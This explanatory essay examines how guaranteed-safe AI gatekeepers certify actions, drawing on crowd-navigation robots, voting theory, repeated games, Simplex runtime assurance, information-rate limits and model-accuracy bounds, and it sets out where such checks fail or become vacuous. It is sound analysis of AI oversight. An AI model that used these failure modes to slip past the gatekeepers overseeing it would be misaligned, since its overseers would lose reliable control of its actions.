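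In the cafeteria experiment at the California Institute of Technology, Trautman collected 488 runs of a real robot over about three months, using four planners and human operators who steered it remotely. The best cooperative planner, which also modelled where people were heading, did about as well as the human operators at densities near one person per square metre. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version, gives the density as 0.8. A planner that predicted each person separately behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. A simpler planner, which only adjusted its speed to avoid collisions, was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

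These results strongly support modeling lunchtime crowds as cooperative, though Trautman followed the robot closely in case he had to stop it, which may have changed how people behaved. They are not a safety certificate, because the best planner still behaved unsafely in some runs and did better than the other planners by relying on people to cooperate.

Cooperative planning also takes a lot of computation. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, estimates that sampling the joint paths of n people over T steps requires on the order of 2^(2nT) samples, or about 10^30 for five people and ten steps. In the cafeteria, the robot considered only the five people it was most likely to hit and approximated the rest of the calculation.

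Researchers are still working on the problem, as *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) shows. One approach is to base safety margins on the robot's measured prediction errors rather than on everything people could do. In *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*, Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) compared planners with and without such margins in 300 pairs of simulated runs with a moving obstacle. The margins reduced the share of runs with physical contact from 10 per cent to 1.33 per cent (four runs) and added only 0.68 seconds to the average journey. *CoCoNav* (2026) reports efficient navigation and few collisions in simulated crowds of three densities, but ten trials per setting are too few to measure rare collisions. Such margins keep a robot moving because they leave out the least likely movements, which are the ones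 an opponent would choose.

### Whether the worst case is realistic

Hardly anyone would chase a robot around a cafeteria, so planning for it seems excessive. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic models of people have often made automated systems too cautious even in ordinary situations. They want models with "appropriate pessimism", but consider obtaining them from data an open problem.

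The opponent in the game also has unusual motives and powers. It wants only to cause a failure, loses nothing by causing one, and controls everyone whose behaviour the model leaves open. A trader who manipulates a market wants a profit, and will probably stop when the manipulation costs more than it earns. Eighty households are unlikely to conspire against a warehouse. A guarantee that holds against the game's opponent also covers these milder cases, but often no such guarantee exists.

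However, a sequence of events that would almost never happen by chance may be easy to cause on purpose. In the game with D at 1.2, a coin toss could decide which way the disturbance pushes in each time unit. The state would then move from the centre to the edge in 50 time units, against the controller's full resistance, only if all 50 pushes went the same way. The chance of that is about 1 in 560 trillion. An opponent who understands the game can do it every time, and a long record of random pushes would give the controller no warning.

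In an example from Chen and Sankaranarayanan, a more exhaustive search found a violation that random simulations had missed. A capable adversary carries out that kind of search on the real system. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest searching for violations beforehand by training a simulated human opponent against the AI. This could reveal many weaknesses, but if the simulated opponent finds none, a more capable one still might.

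The objection is therefore convincing for a cafeteria, where nobody gains much by hitting a robot, but not for fraud, financial markets or election campaigns. People in those fields can gain money or power, and they can study how the system responds before they act. A saboteur can also recruit ordinary customers or frighten them with a rumour, so an analyst cannot safely allow for extreme behaviour only from suspected opponents and assume that everyone else behaves normally.

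### When doing nothing fails too

Leaving an AI switched off avoids failures only if the situation is safe without it, which limits Bajcsy and Fisac's remark that people could do this if avoiding failures were enough. In the one-number game with D at 0.8, a controller that does nothing can guarantee safety for only 12.5 time units when starting from the centre, while an active one can guarantee it forever. With D at 1.2, doing nothing guarantees safety for a little over 8 time units, and pushing back guarantees it for 50. A parked robot is not safe from a determined pursuer either, because the pursuer can walk into it.

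Once the robust safe set is empty, a gatekeeper that requires permanent safety must reject every option, including inaction. The system will still do something by default, and no certificate will cover the result. Dalrymple's sample specification would still permit inaction, but the controller would then have a valid certificate while the state drifted out of the safe zone.

The equation for V still distinguishes between the options after the yes-or-no test has rejected them all. In the game with D at 1.2, it shows that pushing back gains about 42 time units over doing nothing. Chatterjee and colleagues mention work on *best-effort* strategies for games that a player cannot be sure of winning. A gatekeeper that reported how long each action could guarantee safety would at least let the operator choose the one that leaves the most time to find help.

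## Collective decisions in which almost any outcome can be reached

A group can reach an outcome that most of its members dislike even when nobody is trying to harm it. Suppose three voters divide 100 units of money by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. They start from a nearly equal split, and someone proposes three changes in turn.

| Current division | Proposal | Who gains and votes for it |
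|---|---|---|
| (33, 33, 34) | (50, 50, 0) | Voters 1 and 2 |
| (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | Voters 1 and 3 |
| (60, 0, 40) | (0, 1, 99) | Voters 2 and 3 |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one. Voter 1 was on the winning side twice and ends with nothing.

The *agenda setter*, who chooses the proposals, could have steered the group to almost any other division. The only exceptions are the three divisions that give one voter everything, because a proposal passes only if two voters each get more than before. A certificate that covered every possible agenda could rule out only those three divisions.

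### McKelvey's theorem

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that this is the normal situation when a group votes on more than one issue. In terms of reachable sets, the state is the current policy, and one policy *beats* another if more voters prefer it. If R(k) contains every policy that k or fewer votes can produce, then

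R(k+1) = R(k) and every policy that beats some policy in R(k)

McKelvey's theorem implies that every policy belongs to R(k) for some k, wherever the voting starts. No set of policies smaller than the whole space is invariant, so a guarantee with no end date can't exclude anything. The theorem needs three conditions:

1. Policies are points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as a tax rate and a level of spending, and any point can be proposed.
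2. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it.
3. No policy is unbeaten.

To use this to control the outcome, the setter must also know every voter's preferences and be free to hold as many votes as necessary. The voters must be *sincere*, meaning they always vote for whichever of the two policies on offer they prefer, without thinking about later votes.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) relaxed the second condition, requiring only that preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The votes can even lead to a policy that the group could change to benefit someone without harming anyone.

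The third condition usually fails when there is only one issue. If council members favour taxes of 20, 24 and 30 per cent, and each dislikes a tax more the further it is from their favourite, then 24 per cent beats every alternative. With two issues and an odd number of voters, a policy is unbeaten only if one voter's ideal point lies exactly on it and the other voters pair off on exactly opposite sides of it (Miller 2014, *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*). This arrangement is unlikely, and a slight change in one voter's opinion can destroy it.

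McKelvey's sequence of votes generally has to jump around the policy space. Norman Schofield studied what happens if policy can change only gradually. In two dimensions, according to Miller, this keeps policy essentially within the *Pareto set*, the policies that cannot be changed without making someone worse off. In more dimensions, policy can leave that set. Schofield's *Generic Instability of Majority Rule* (1983) shows that, for almost all smooth preferences, an odd number of voters have no unbeaten policy in two or more dimensions. In three dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority votes can lead from any policy to any other in the same region. In four or more, there is only one region. With an even number of voters, each result requires one more dimension.

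### Repeated games and market demand

Assuming people are rational may not narrow the outcomes much either. Suppose two warehouses each charge a high or a low price every week. They each earn 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper warehouse earns 4 and the other earns nothing. In a single week, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge the low price.

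If the game continues indefinitely, each warehouse can threaten to charge the low price forever if the other undercuts it. Undercutting then gains 1 this week and loses 2 in every later week. The threat can keep prices high if both warehouses value next week's profit at least a third as much as this week's.

The *folk theorem* extends this reasoning to other repeated games. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone. Here, a warehouse's average profit could be anything from just above 1 to just below 3⅔. With no assumption about behaviour, the range would be 0 to 4, so assuming equilibrium excludes only the ends of that range. A certificate that covered every equilibrium could guarantee each warehouse an average profit of at least 1, but it could not guarantee customers anything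 about the price in a particular week.

Markets with many buyers pose a related problem. In the early 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu examined what individual rationality implies about total demand. Suppose consumers sell what they own and buy the best combination of goods they can afford. *Excess demand* is the amount of each good that they want minus the amount that they already have. If their preferences are well behaved, excess demand varies continuously with prices. It also has two other properties:

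- doubling every price changes nothing, and
- the total value of excess demand is zero at any prices.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem states that there are essentially no further restrictions on excess demand. As long as prices stay above some minimum, any function with these properties is exactly the excess demand of some group of rational consumers, with no more consumers than goods.

A certificate based on rationality alone could therefore rule out a shortage of every good at once, because the total value of excess demand would then be positive. But it could not rule out a good whose demand rises with its price, or guarantee that prices settle down. If each price rises at a rate equal to the excess demand for its good, prices can move as chaotically as solutions of the Lorenz equations with only four goods.

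Better data can restore some restrictions. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that some combinations of market prices and individual incomes are inconsistent with any set of rational consumers. Under the same assumption of rationality, a verifier who knows how income is distributed can therefore rule out more outcomes than a verifier who sees only market totals.

### How far one vote can move a policy

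McKelvey's theorem puts no limit on the number of votes an agenda setter may need to reach a chosen policy, and it may be large. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) calculates how far policy can move in a given number of votes. It uses *median lines*, which have no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. If all the median lines met at one point, the policy at that point would be unbeaten. Usually they only pass close to one another, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches them all.

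Let r be the yolk's radius and d the distance from its centre to the current policy. The current policy beats every alternative more than 2r further from the centre. After k votes, the policy is therefore no further from the centre than

d + 2kr

This bound holds for sincere voters, whatever agenda the setter chooses. It widens by the same amount at every vote, much as the range of stock did in the warehouse with a fixed order. If r is 1 and the policy starts 2 from the centre, then after ten votes it is at most 22 from the centre.

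The setter can get close to this limit only by swinging the policy back and forth across the yolk, so a rule against large changes restricts the setter considerably. Feld and colleagues consider a yolk of radius 1 and a rule that no proposal may differ from the current policy by more than 6. From a distance of 10, one vote can then move the policy outward by at most 0.58, compared with 2 without the rule. From a distance of 30, one vote can move it outward by at most 0.2, though moving it inward is easy from either distance.

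The bound is most useful when the yolk is small. In simulations Miller reports, the yolk for several hundred scattered voters had about a quarter of the radius typical of small groups. But polarisation makes the yolk larger. Miller gives an example of 435 voters in clusters of 218 and 217, which resembles the contemporary US House of Representatives. The large yolk lies beside the majority cluster, and it moves beside the other cluster if one voter changes sides. A verifier who was unsure about one seat would have to cover both positions.

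### Voters who look ahead

Sincere voters are easy to manipulate because they ignore where each vote will lead. Strategic voters take this into account, which rules out many policies as outcomes. A policy x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The *uncovered set*, which Miller proposed in 1980, contains every policy that no other policy covers. If one policy beats all the others, it is the only member.

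If the setter must announce the whole agenda in advance and the voters know one another's preferences, the setter can't obtain any policy that the current one covers, according to a proof by Shepsle and Weingast that Feld and colleagues cite. The outcome is then at most d + 4r from the centre of the yolk, however many votes there are. The uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre. In Miller's computer calculations, its boundary is usually about 2r to 2.5r from the centre.

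McKelvey's *Covering, dominance, and institution-free properties of social change* (1986) shows that this set contains the equilibrium outcomes of three institutions, including two-candidate elections and cooperation in small committees. A verifier who uses the set therefore doesn't have to know which of these institutions will make the decision. The set also gives some assurance about the quality of the outcome. *A note on the McKelvey uncovered set and Pareto optimality* shows that if an observer knows only which policy in each pair a majority prefers, the uncovered policies are exactly those the observer can be sure lie in the Pareto set.

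But strategic voting hardly narrows the possible outcomes when people divide money. *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems* (Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton, 2003) shows that with three voters the uncovered set contains every division except the three that give everything to one person. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units, a setter could exploit strategic voters by announcing a vote between (33, 33, 34) and (0, 1, 99), followed by a vote between the winner and (60, 0, 40). Voter 2 can see that (33, 33, 34) would lose the second vote, leaving voter 2 with nothing, and so supports (0, 1, 99) in the first vote to be sure of one unit.

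A shared interest can make the uncovered set much smaller. Suppose the three voters can also spend money on a public project, and each unit spent is worth 0.6 units to every voter. Spending all 100 units on it gives each voter 60. No alternative gives two voters more than 60 each, so this policy beats every other and is the only one in the uncovered set. Dutta and colleagues show that the same is true whenever a unit of spending is worth more than half a unit to each voter. If it is worth less than a third of a unit, the uncovered set again includes every way of dividing the money that gives some to at least two people. A verifier would therefore have to know how much voters value the project before relying on the uncovered set.

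Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, question whether strategic voting limits the agenda setter at all. Earlier models usually fixed the agenda in advance, but a committee chair can often choose the next proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Their example has three voters and four policies, which the setter ranks w, x, y, z from best to worst. The current policy is z. A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w.

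With three rounds left, the setter proposes y. If y passes, the setter has time to move to x and then to w. If it fails, the setter can still get to y and then x. The voters are therefore choosing between w and x as the final outcome, and a majority prefers w, so y passes. The next two proposals pass for similar reasons. Although the voters foresee everything correctly, they end with a policy that each of them likes less than the original.

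Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter gets their favourite policy in every equilibrium if the problem is *manipulable*, meaning that for any policy other than the favourite, there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. Problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable, and so is any problem in which a proposal can include payments to voters. With payments, three rounds are enough under simple majority rule.

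The result depends on a deadline. If the voters could reconsider indefinitely, the setter would have much less power. A verifier could therefore be wrong to assume that a deadline makes the outcome safer by leaving less time for votes.

### What committees and legislatures do

Real committees behave less erratically than McKelvey's theorem permits. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott ran three series of voting experiments to test 16 theories of what committees would choose. They rejected 12 of the theories, but the outcomes did not scatter across the whole space, and Fiorina and Plott wondered whether an unknown theory could explain the results. Bianco, Kam and colleagues later calculated the uncovered set for one of the series in *The uncovered set and its applications* (2017). That set contained the final policies of 12 of the 15 committees, and another committee's policy lay very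 close to its boundary.

A certificate based on the uncovered set would still have failed for three committees. The set can also be large and sensitive to small changes. Bianco and colleagues designed two five-person committees that differed only in one member's ideal point. The uncovered set filled about 64 per cent of the Pareto set in one and 18 per cent in the other.

These experiments also provide little evidence about what a determined agenda setter could achieve. In their own experiments, Bianco and colleagues picked members at random to make proposals and let the majority decide when to stop. A setter looking for a route to an extreme policy might find one that random proposers would almost never take.

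Evidence from legislatures is harder to interpret. Policies often stay the same for years, but Bianco and colleagues point out that this could result from rules, a compromise, a shortage of proposals that could pass, or luck. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to know what the same legislators would have done under simple majority rule alone. Stable policies are also consistent with agenda control, since a powerful agenda setter whose opinions never change would produce them. Ali and colleagues cite findings that congressional committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural authority.

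### Rules, and who can change them

In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle offered another explanation for stability. Legislatures divide work among committees, give each one a jurisdiction and restrict amendments. These rules can prevent the votes that would complete a cycle. The result is a *structure-induced equilibrium*, a policy that is stable because of both the rules and the members' preferences.

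Suppose three council members, A, B and C, are deciding how many millions to spend on parks and roads. Writing each budget as (parks, roads), A wants (0, 6), B wants (3, 0) and C wants (9, 3), and each prefers budgets closer to the one they want. If the council votes on one item at a time, the median preference wins each vote and the budget is (3, 3). No change to parks alone or roads alone can beat it. But if members may propose changing both at once, (4, 5) beats it with the support of A and C. Voting on one item at a time therefore reduces the reachable set from almost every budget to just one.

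This certificate assumes that members vote sincerely. A and C could trade votes and reach (4, 5) without breaking the rule. A would support more money for parks, and C would then support more for roads. The rule makes this trade riskier for A, because C could take the extra money for parks and then vote against the roads.

The council might also change the rule. Bianco and colleagues note that procedures are usually subject to majority vote themselves. A and C would both gain from (4, 5) and together form a majority, so they could suspend the rule and then pass that budget. A verifier therefore has to treat the rules as part of the state. If two members can suspend the rule, the certificate for (3, 3) holds only until they do. If suspension needs all three votes, B would block it.

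Requiring more votes for the policy itself can also help. Miller states a theorem by Joseph Greenberg for n voters and m dimensions: an unbeaten policy always exists if a proposal needs more than

m n / (m + 1)

votes. For a council of nine, seven votes are enough with up to three issues, and eight with up to seven. With eight issues, only unanimity gives this guarantee. McKelvey and Schofield (1984), in *Structural Instability of the Core*, prove results in the other direction. If a proposal needs six votes out of nine, an unbeaten policy almost never exists once there are five or more dimensions.

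Money again makes the problem worse. Dividing a fixed sum among nine members is an eight-dimensional choice, so only a unanimity rule guarantees a policy that no alternative can beat. Ali and colleagues similarly find that when proposals can include payments, the setter can obtain their favourite policy under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. A unanimity rule lets the verifier certify that no sincere voter will end up worse off than at the start, but it may keep a bad policy in place for years.

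Rules that forbid an outcome directly are easier to rely on than rules that only make people unlikely to vote for it, because the verifier needs no theory of how people vote or compete. If the city's charter limits spending on parks to $5 million and the treasury will not pay more, the limit holds regardless of the agenda or what the members promise one another. A price ceiling could protect the warehouses' customers in the same way, although the folk theorem still leaves every lower price possible.

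The verifier needs evidence that nobody can change the limit during the period the certificate covers, and that the treasury will enforce it. This evidence still concerns human behaviour, but it is much easier to collect than evidence about how every member would vote on every possible budget.

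## Short horizons, re-measurement and fallback

A certificate needs less evidence if it covers less time. If a gatekeeper can check every month that a council is within its spending limit and certify one more month, nobody has to prove that the council will keep the limit for ten years. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI similarly propose verifying a limited period, watching whether events match the world model, and handing control to a trusted backup system if they don't.

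### Certify, observe, certify again

The backup is a *fallback*, a simple policy already shown to keep the system safe when it starts in any of a known set of recoverable states. In the warehouse, one round of the design works as follows.

1. The gatekeeper computes the reachable set for the next few weeks under the order that the AI proposes.
2. It approves the order only if the set contains no unsafe state and the fallback could take over from every state in which the period might end.
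3. The manager places the order, waits a week and counts the stock.
4. The gatekeeper discards every state that the count rules out, and starts the next round from the states that remain.
5. If the next proposal fails its check, the fallback takes over.

Suppose demand is 8 to 12 units a week and the manager always orders 10. Starting from 50 units, the stock after two weeks could be from 46 to 54. If the manager then counts 47, the stock two weeks later could be from 43 to 51. Without the count, the range would have been 42 to 58.

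If the manager counts 57 instead, no possible state remains, so either the count is wrong or demand has left the range the model assumes. The guarantee applies only to the model, so counting is still useful for checking whether the model fits, although some critics think it odd to monitor a system that comes with a guarantee.

### Short proofs that chain together

A gatekeeper that skipped the second half of step 2 could correctly certify each week as safe until no safe order was left. Suppose weekly demand can reach 30 units but orders are limited to 20. From a stock of 50, an order of 20 leaves at least 40 units, so it passes a one-week check. If customers take 30 every week, the same order passes again at 40, 30, 20 and 10. After these five correct certificates, the warehouse is empty and every possible order fails the check.

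Engineers prevent this with a *terminal safe set*, a set of states in which a known policy can keep the system forever. They use it in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the result and plans again. Every plan must end in the terminal set. When the controller replans, it then has at least one safe plan, because it can follow the rest of the previous plan and then apply the known policy for one step. As long as the model is right, the controller can keep renewing its short-term safety proof indefinitely.

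The terminal set has to lie inside the robust safe set, which is empty when demand can reach 30. A gatekeeper that required a terminal set would therefore reject the first order. Short horizons make the computation easier and keep the sets small, but they can't create a safe state for the plan to end in.

The *Simplex architecture* applies the same idea to controllers that nobody can verify. An unverified advanced controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a verified baseline controller while the baseline can still keep the system safe. Verifying the baseline in advance can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. In this version, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the baseline controller, which may also be faulty, extends it into a short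 sequence. The decision module accepts the sequence only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that under every disturbance the model allows, the system stays safe while it carries out the commands and then repeats the last one forever.

The module stores each sequence it accepts and carries out its first command. If it rejects the next proposal, or runs out of time to check it, it continues with the stored sequence. Safety follows by induction, because the module starts with a permanently safe sequence and replaces it only with another permanently safe one. The sequence may be short, but it has to end somewhere safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and a group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until a person intervenes.

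They tested the design on simulated F-16s that used imperfect neural networks to avoid collisions. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other when the networks acted alone. With the decision module, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With 15 aircraft and the module, it was 1,500.5 feet. These checks used a single predicted future. In a separate test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues added uncertainty about positions and speeds. Computing the reachable sets took about two milliseconds, but uncertainty about speeds made the sets widen over time because the stored commands could not be adjusted in response to events.

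That would exclude this version for the warehouse, where no fixed list of orders stays safe forever, even with demand of 8 to 12 units. The fallback has to be a rule that uses the latest count, such as ordering 60 − x. Mehmood and colleagues mention invariant sets as one way to get such rules.

They also note that a decision module could trivially guarantee safety by rejecting every new sequence. They therefore prove, in a second theorem, that the advanced controller stays in charge if its commands always leave a way back and the other two components always find and recognise one.

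### How much a controller has to know

Feedback can hold even an unstable system in a narrow range. Take the earlier quantity that doubles at every step and then receives a shock w between −1 and 1. Suppose that a controller measures x exactly and subtracts twice its value:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t),  with u(t) = −2x(t)

The doubling cancels out and only the latest shock remains, so x stays between −1 and 1 forever. If the measurement can be wrong by up to e, the limits become ±(1 + 2e). Measuring less often widens the limits much more.

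| Steps between exact measurements | Range that the controller can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −3 to 3 |
| 5 | −31 to 31 |
| 10 | −1,023 to 1,023 |

The *data-rate theorem* states how much information any controller needs. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, explain the idea behind it. With n bits, a controller can distinguish at most 2^n states, so it can choose among at most 2^n responses. If uncertainty doubles at each step, the controller has to halve it at each step to keep up, which takes one bit. For a linear system whose matrix has eigenvalues a₁, a₂ and so on, the minimum number of bits per step is

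Σ max(0, log₂ |aᵢ|)

The minimum information rate, in bits per unit of time, is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents divided by ln 2. Keeping the Lorenz equations close to a chosen chaotic path, with an exponent of about 0.9, would therefore take at least 1.3 bits per time unit. With less information, uncertainty grows faster than any controller can correct it.

A less ambitious goal may need less information. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) studies how to keep a system anywhere inside a chaotic region. Its lower bound on the information needed is the sum of the positive exponents minus a term for the instability that doesn't lead out of the region. If the region already contains an attractor, the controller needs no information at all. The logistic map, for example, stays between 0 and 1 without control, but holding it at its unstable resting point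 of 3/4 takes one bit per step. Guaranteeing a broad range therefore takes little information but excludes little, and a narrower guarantee takes more.

### Slow and noisy statistics

The demands on social statistics can look modest when counted in bits. Tracking an outbreak that doubles every five days takes only a fifth of a bit a day, and a daily case count carries far more. Tracking a thousand independent outbreaks would take 200 bits a day, less than a text message.

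Infrequent reports are a bigger problem. Suppose a panic doubles in size every week, and a statistics office measures it once a quarter, to within 1 per cent of the possible range. Each report provides enough information to distinguish about 100 cases, which is less than 7 bits, but the uncertainty doubles 13 times between reports, which takes 13 bits to offset. No controller could contain the panic with these reports. In theory, they would have to arrive at least about every six weeks or be accurate to at least one part in 8,192, and these are only the minimum requirements.

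Kawan and Yüksel also assume that information arrives without delay. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, show what delay costs in a linear system. If deviations grow at a rate p and the controller reacts after a delay τ, some measurement noise reaches the system amplified by a factor of at least

e^(pτ)

whatever the controller does. A person who balances a light stick on one hand reacts after about 0.3 seconds. For a stick with an effective length of one metre, the factor is at least 2.6. For one of 25 centimetres it is at least 6.5, which is why short sticks are harder to balance.

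Epidemics have the same structure on a scale of days. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, fitted a model to the first outbreaks in four countries and asked whether governments could use daily test reports to control the epidemic. He found that a carefully designed controller can hold a growing epidemic to a planned path only if the total delay is less than 0.225 of the doubling time. The table compares that limit with his estimated delays. Its last column applies Leong and Doyle's formula to the same numbers.

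| Country | Delay before a change shows in reports | Doubling time shortly before lockdown | Longest workable delay | Minimum amplification of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 12 days | 4.3 days | 1.0 days | 6.9 |
| Italy | 9 days | 5.2 days | 1.2 days | 3.3 |
| France | 12 days | 5.3 days | 1.2 days | 4.8 |
| UK | 10 days | 5.8 days | 1.3 days | 3.3 |

Governments also took two to four days to decide and act, which makes the comparison worse. Casella concludes that steering would probably fail if each infected person infected more than about 1.1 others. Halving the delay would raise this threshold only to 1.2. He cautions that his limit is a benchmark for linear controllers and that no theorem extends it to every policy. But *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) finds, in a different model, that control also becomes unstable when the delay is too long compared with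 the time people stay infectious.

Better measurement can shorten the delay before a government sees a new policy's effect. *Using random testing to manage a safe exit from the COVID-19 lockdown* (2020) proposes testing a random sample of the population every day, which would show the effect sooner than waiting for people to fall ill. The government could then try to reopen at a higher level of infection than it otherwise would.

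A government can also fall back on restrictions strong enough to make the epidemic shrink, giving up fine control, but this works only if it starts early. Casella calculates that the number of active cases in Italy peaked at about eight times its level when the lockdown began. Suppose a country has 5,000 intensive-care beds and 4 per cent of active cases need one. The beds are enough for 125,000 cases, but with the same eightfold rise the lockdown has to start at about 15,600, when seven-eighths of the beds are still free. If the government waits until half are full, the epidemic is already outside the recoverable set, and a lockdown can no longer keep cases within capacity.

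### What accumulates from one interval to the next

Each measurement reduces uncertainty about the state, but it doesn't remove the risk that the model will fail in the next interval. If that risk is 0.001 per step, the earlier formula (1 − ε)^n puts the guaranteed probability of safety at about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. A gatekeeper that certifies one decision a day reaches 1,000 steps in less than three years.

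Shorter steps don't necessarily help. If halving the length of a step also halves its risk of model failure, having twice as many steps cancels the gain. Errors in the check itself, such as a miscount, accumulate faster when there are more checks.

A fallback that kept the system safe in nine out of ten model failures would raise the figure after 1,000 steps from 37 to 90 per cent. But this requires the fallback to work when the model is wrong. The rule of ordering 60 − x depends on the same limits on demand as the certificate, so both would fail in a large enough panic.

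Permitted losses accumulate as well. Suppose a specification lets household income fall by at most 1 per cent a month, measured from the start of each month. An AI could meet it for five years while income fell by 45 per cent. The designer can prevent this by measuring from a fixed date, but the gatekeeper must then track all earlier losses and may eventually be unable to permit any more.

### How accurate a model of society has to be

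In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) calculate how much model error a guarantee can tolerate when an AI makes repeated decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. Each person assigns a utility to every possible state of society, and a welfare function, such as the average, combines these utilities. The AI tries to maximise the expected sum of future welfare, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. Its world model gives a probability for each next state.

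A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, with high probability, its expected total is within ε of the best that any policy could achieve. Berdoz and Wattenhofer prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if, for every state and action,

D(p ‖ p̂) < ε²(1 − γ)⁶ / (8ΔU²)

Here p is the true distribution of next states, p̂ is the model's, and ΔU is the range of possible utilities. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The paper's main theorem is equivalent but has (1 − γ)⁴, because it uses the range of total welfare, ΔU/(1 − γ), in place of ΔU. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the sixth power in their conference slides.

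The next table uses utilities from 0 to 1 and a tolerance ε of 0.1. The last column converts the result into the largest permitted error for a single event with a true probability of 50 per cent.

| Discount factor γ | Range of total welfare | Largest permitted divergence | Permitted error in a 50% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 to 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0025 percentage points |
| 0.99 | 0 to 100 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0000025 percentage points |

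To estimate a probability as precisely as the first row requires, a statistician would need about 400 million observations of the same situation, which would take nearly eight million years at one observation a week. The model must also be precise about rare events. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance and the model puts it at one in ten million, the divergence is more than 1,000 times the limit in the first row. If the model gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.

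The limit in the second row is so strict partly because a tolerance of 0.1 is a smaller share of that row's larger total. If the tolerance were 1 per cent of the total in both rows, the permitted divergence for γ = 0.99 would be 1.25 × 10⁻¹³, still 10,000 times smaller than for γ = 0.9. Giving more weight to the distant future therefore requires a much more accurate model.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a policy with a worse model might still do well, but this proof would not cover it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be the main tool for social decisions, and instead propose a gatekeeper for any existing policy. It permits an action only if the best possible policy could still achieve an expected total of at least ω afterwards.

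This is a much easier test, but a poor model can still make it vacuous. With γ at 0.9 and ω at 5, half the maximum, Berdoz and Wattenhofer's formula permits no action once the divergence exceeds about 0.001, even if the model predicts perfect welfare forever. For an event with even odds, that divergence corresponds to an error of about two percentage points. With γ at 0.99 and ω at 50, the error is about a quarter of a percentage point. Berdoz and Wattenhofer acknowledge that an inaccurate model would eventually make the gatekeeper reject every action.

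They add that, if this happens, society is very probably not in a destructive state, meaning one from which no policy could achieve ω. But a good policy may exist without anyone knowing what it is. This gatekeeper could therefore stop in a state from which only an ideal government would recover, whereas a terminal set comes with a policy that the controller can switch to. Their analysis also assumes that people's preferences never change, which is doubtful over the periods for which a high discount factor matters.

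### Time limits don't make checking fast

An AI agent often acts by writing and running programs, so a gatekeeper might limit how long each program can run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that a time limit makes it decidable whether a program is safe, but not quick to decide. His example is the rule that a program must never open a safe. No set of machine-checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one if there is no time limit. With a limit of T steps, the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for T steps and check whether it opens the safe.

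A faster gatekeeper that is always right cannot exist. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to react is therefore wrong, so an always-correct gatekeeper must run for nearly the whole time limit on this program. The program is also short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of T.

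Pérez-Acle ran eight gatekeepers against programs built to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the gatekeeper that simulated the full period was always right, and one that simulated half of it was wrong every time. Random programs were much easier to judge. Among 2.2 million of them, a 32-step test missed at most 0.2 per cent of the unsafe ones at any program length, and a 128-step test missed none.

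The theorem allows a fast checker to be sound if it may refuse some safe programs, which is often acceptable for a gatekeeper. The greater difficulty for social decisions is that nobody can run an isolated copy of society for T steps. Simulating a world model instead brings back all the model's errors.

### What goes wrong in a society

The design depends on having a fallback that works, and few social systems have a tested one. An economy cannot stop and stay safe the way a parked car can. A bank could fall back on suspending withdrawals, but customers who expect this have a reason to withdraw sooner, so announcing the fallback may shrink the set of states from which it works. Lockdowns were also an uncertain fallback in early 2020. Casella cites an analysis of 11 European countries in which the estimated reduction in transmission from lockdown ranged from 10 to 80 per cent. In his own fit,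 the first British lockdown reduced the number of people each case infected only to 0.97, so a slightly weaker lockdown would not have stopped the growth.

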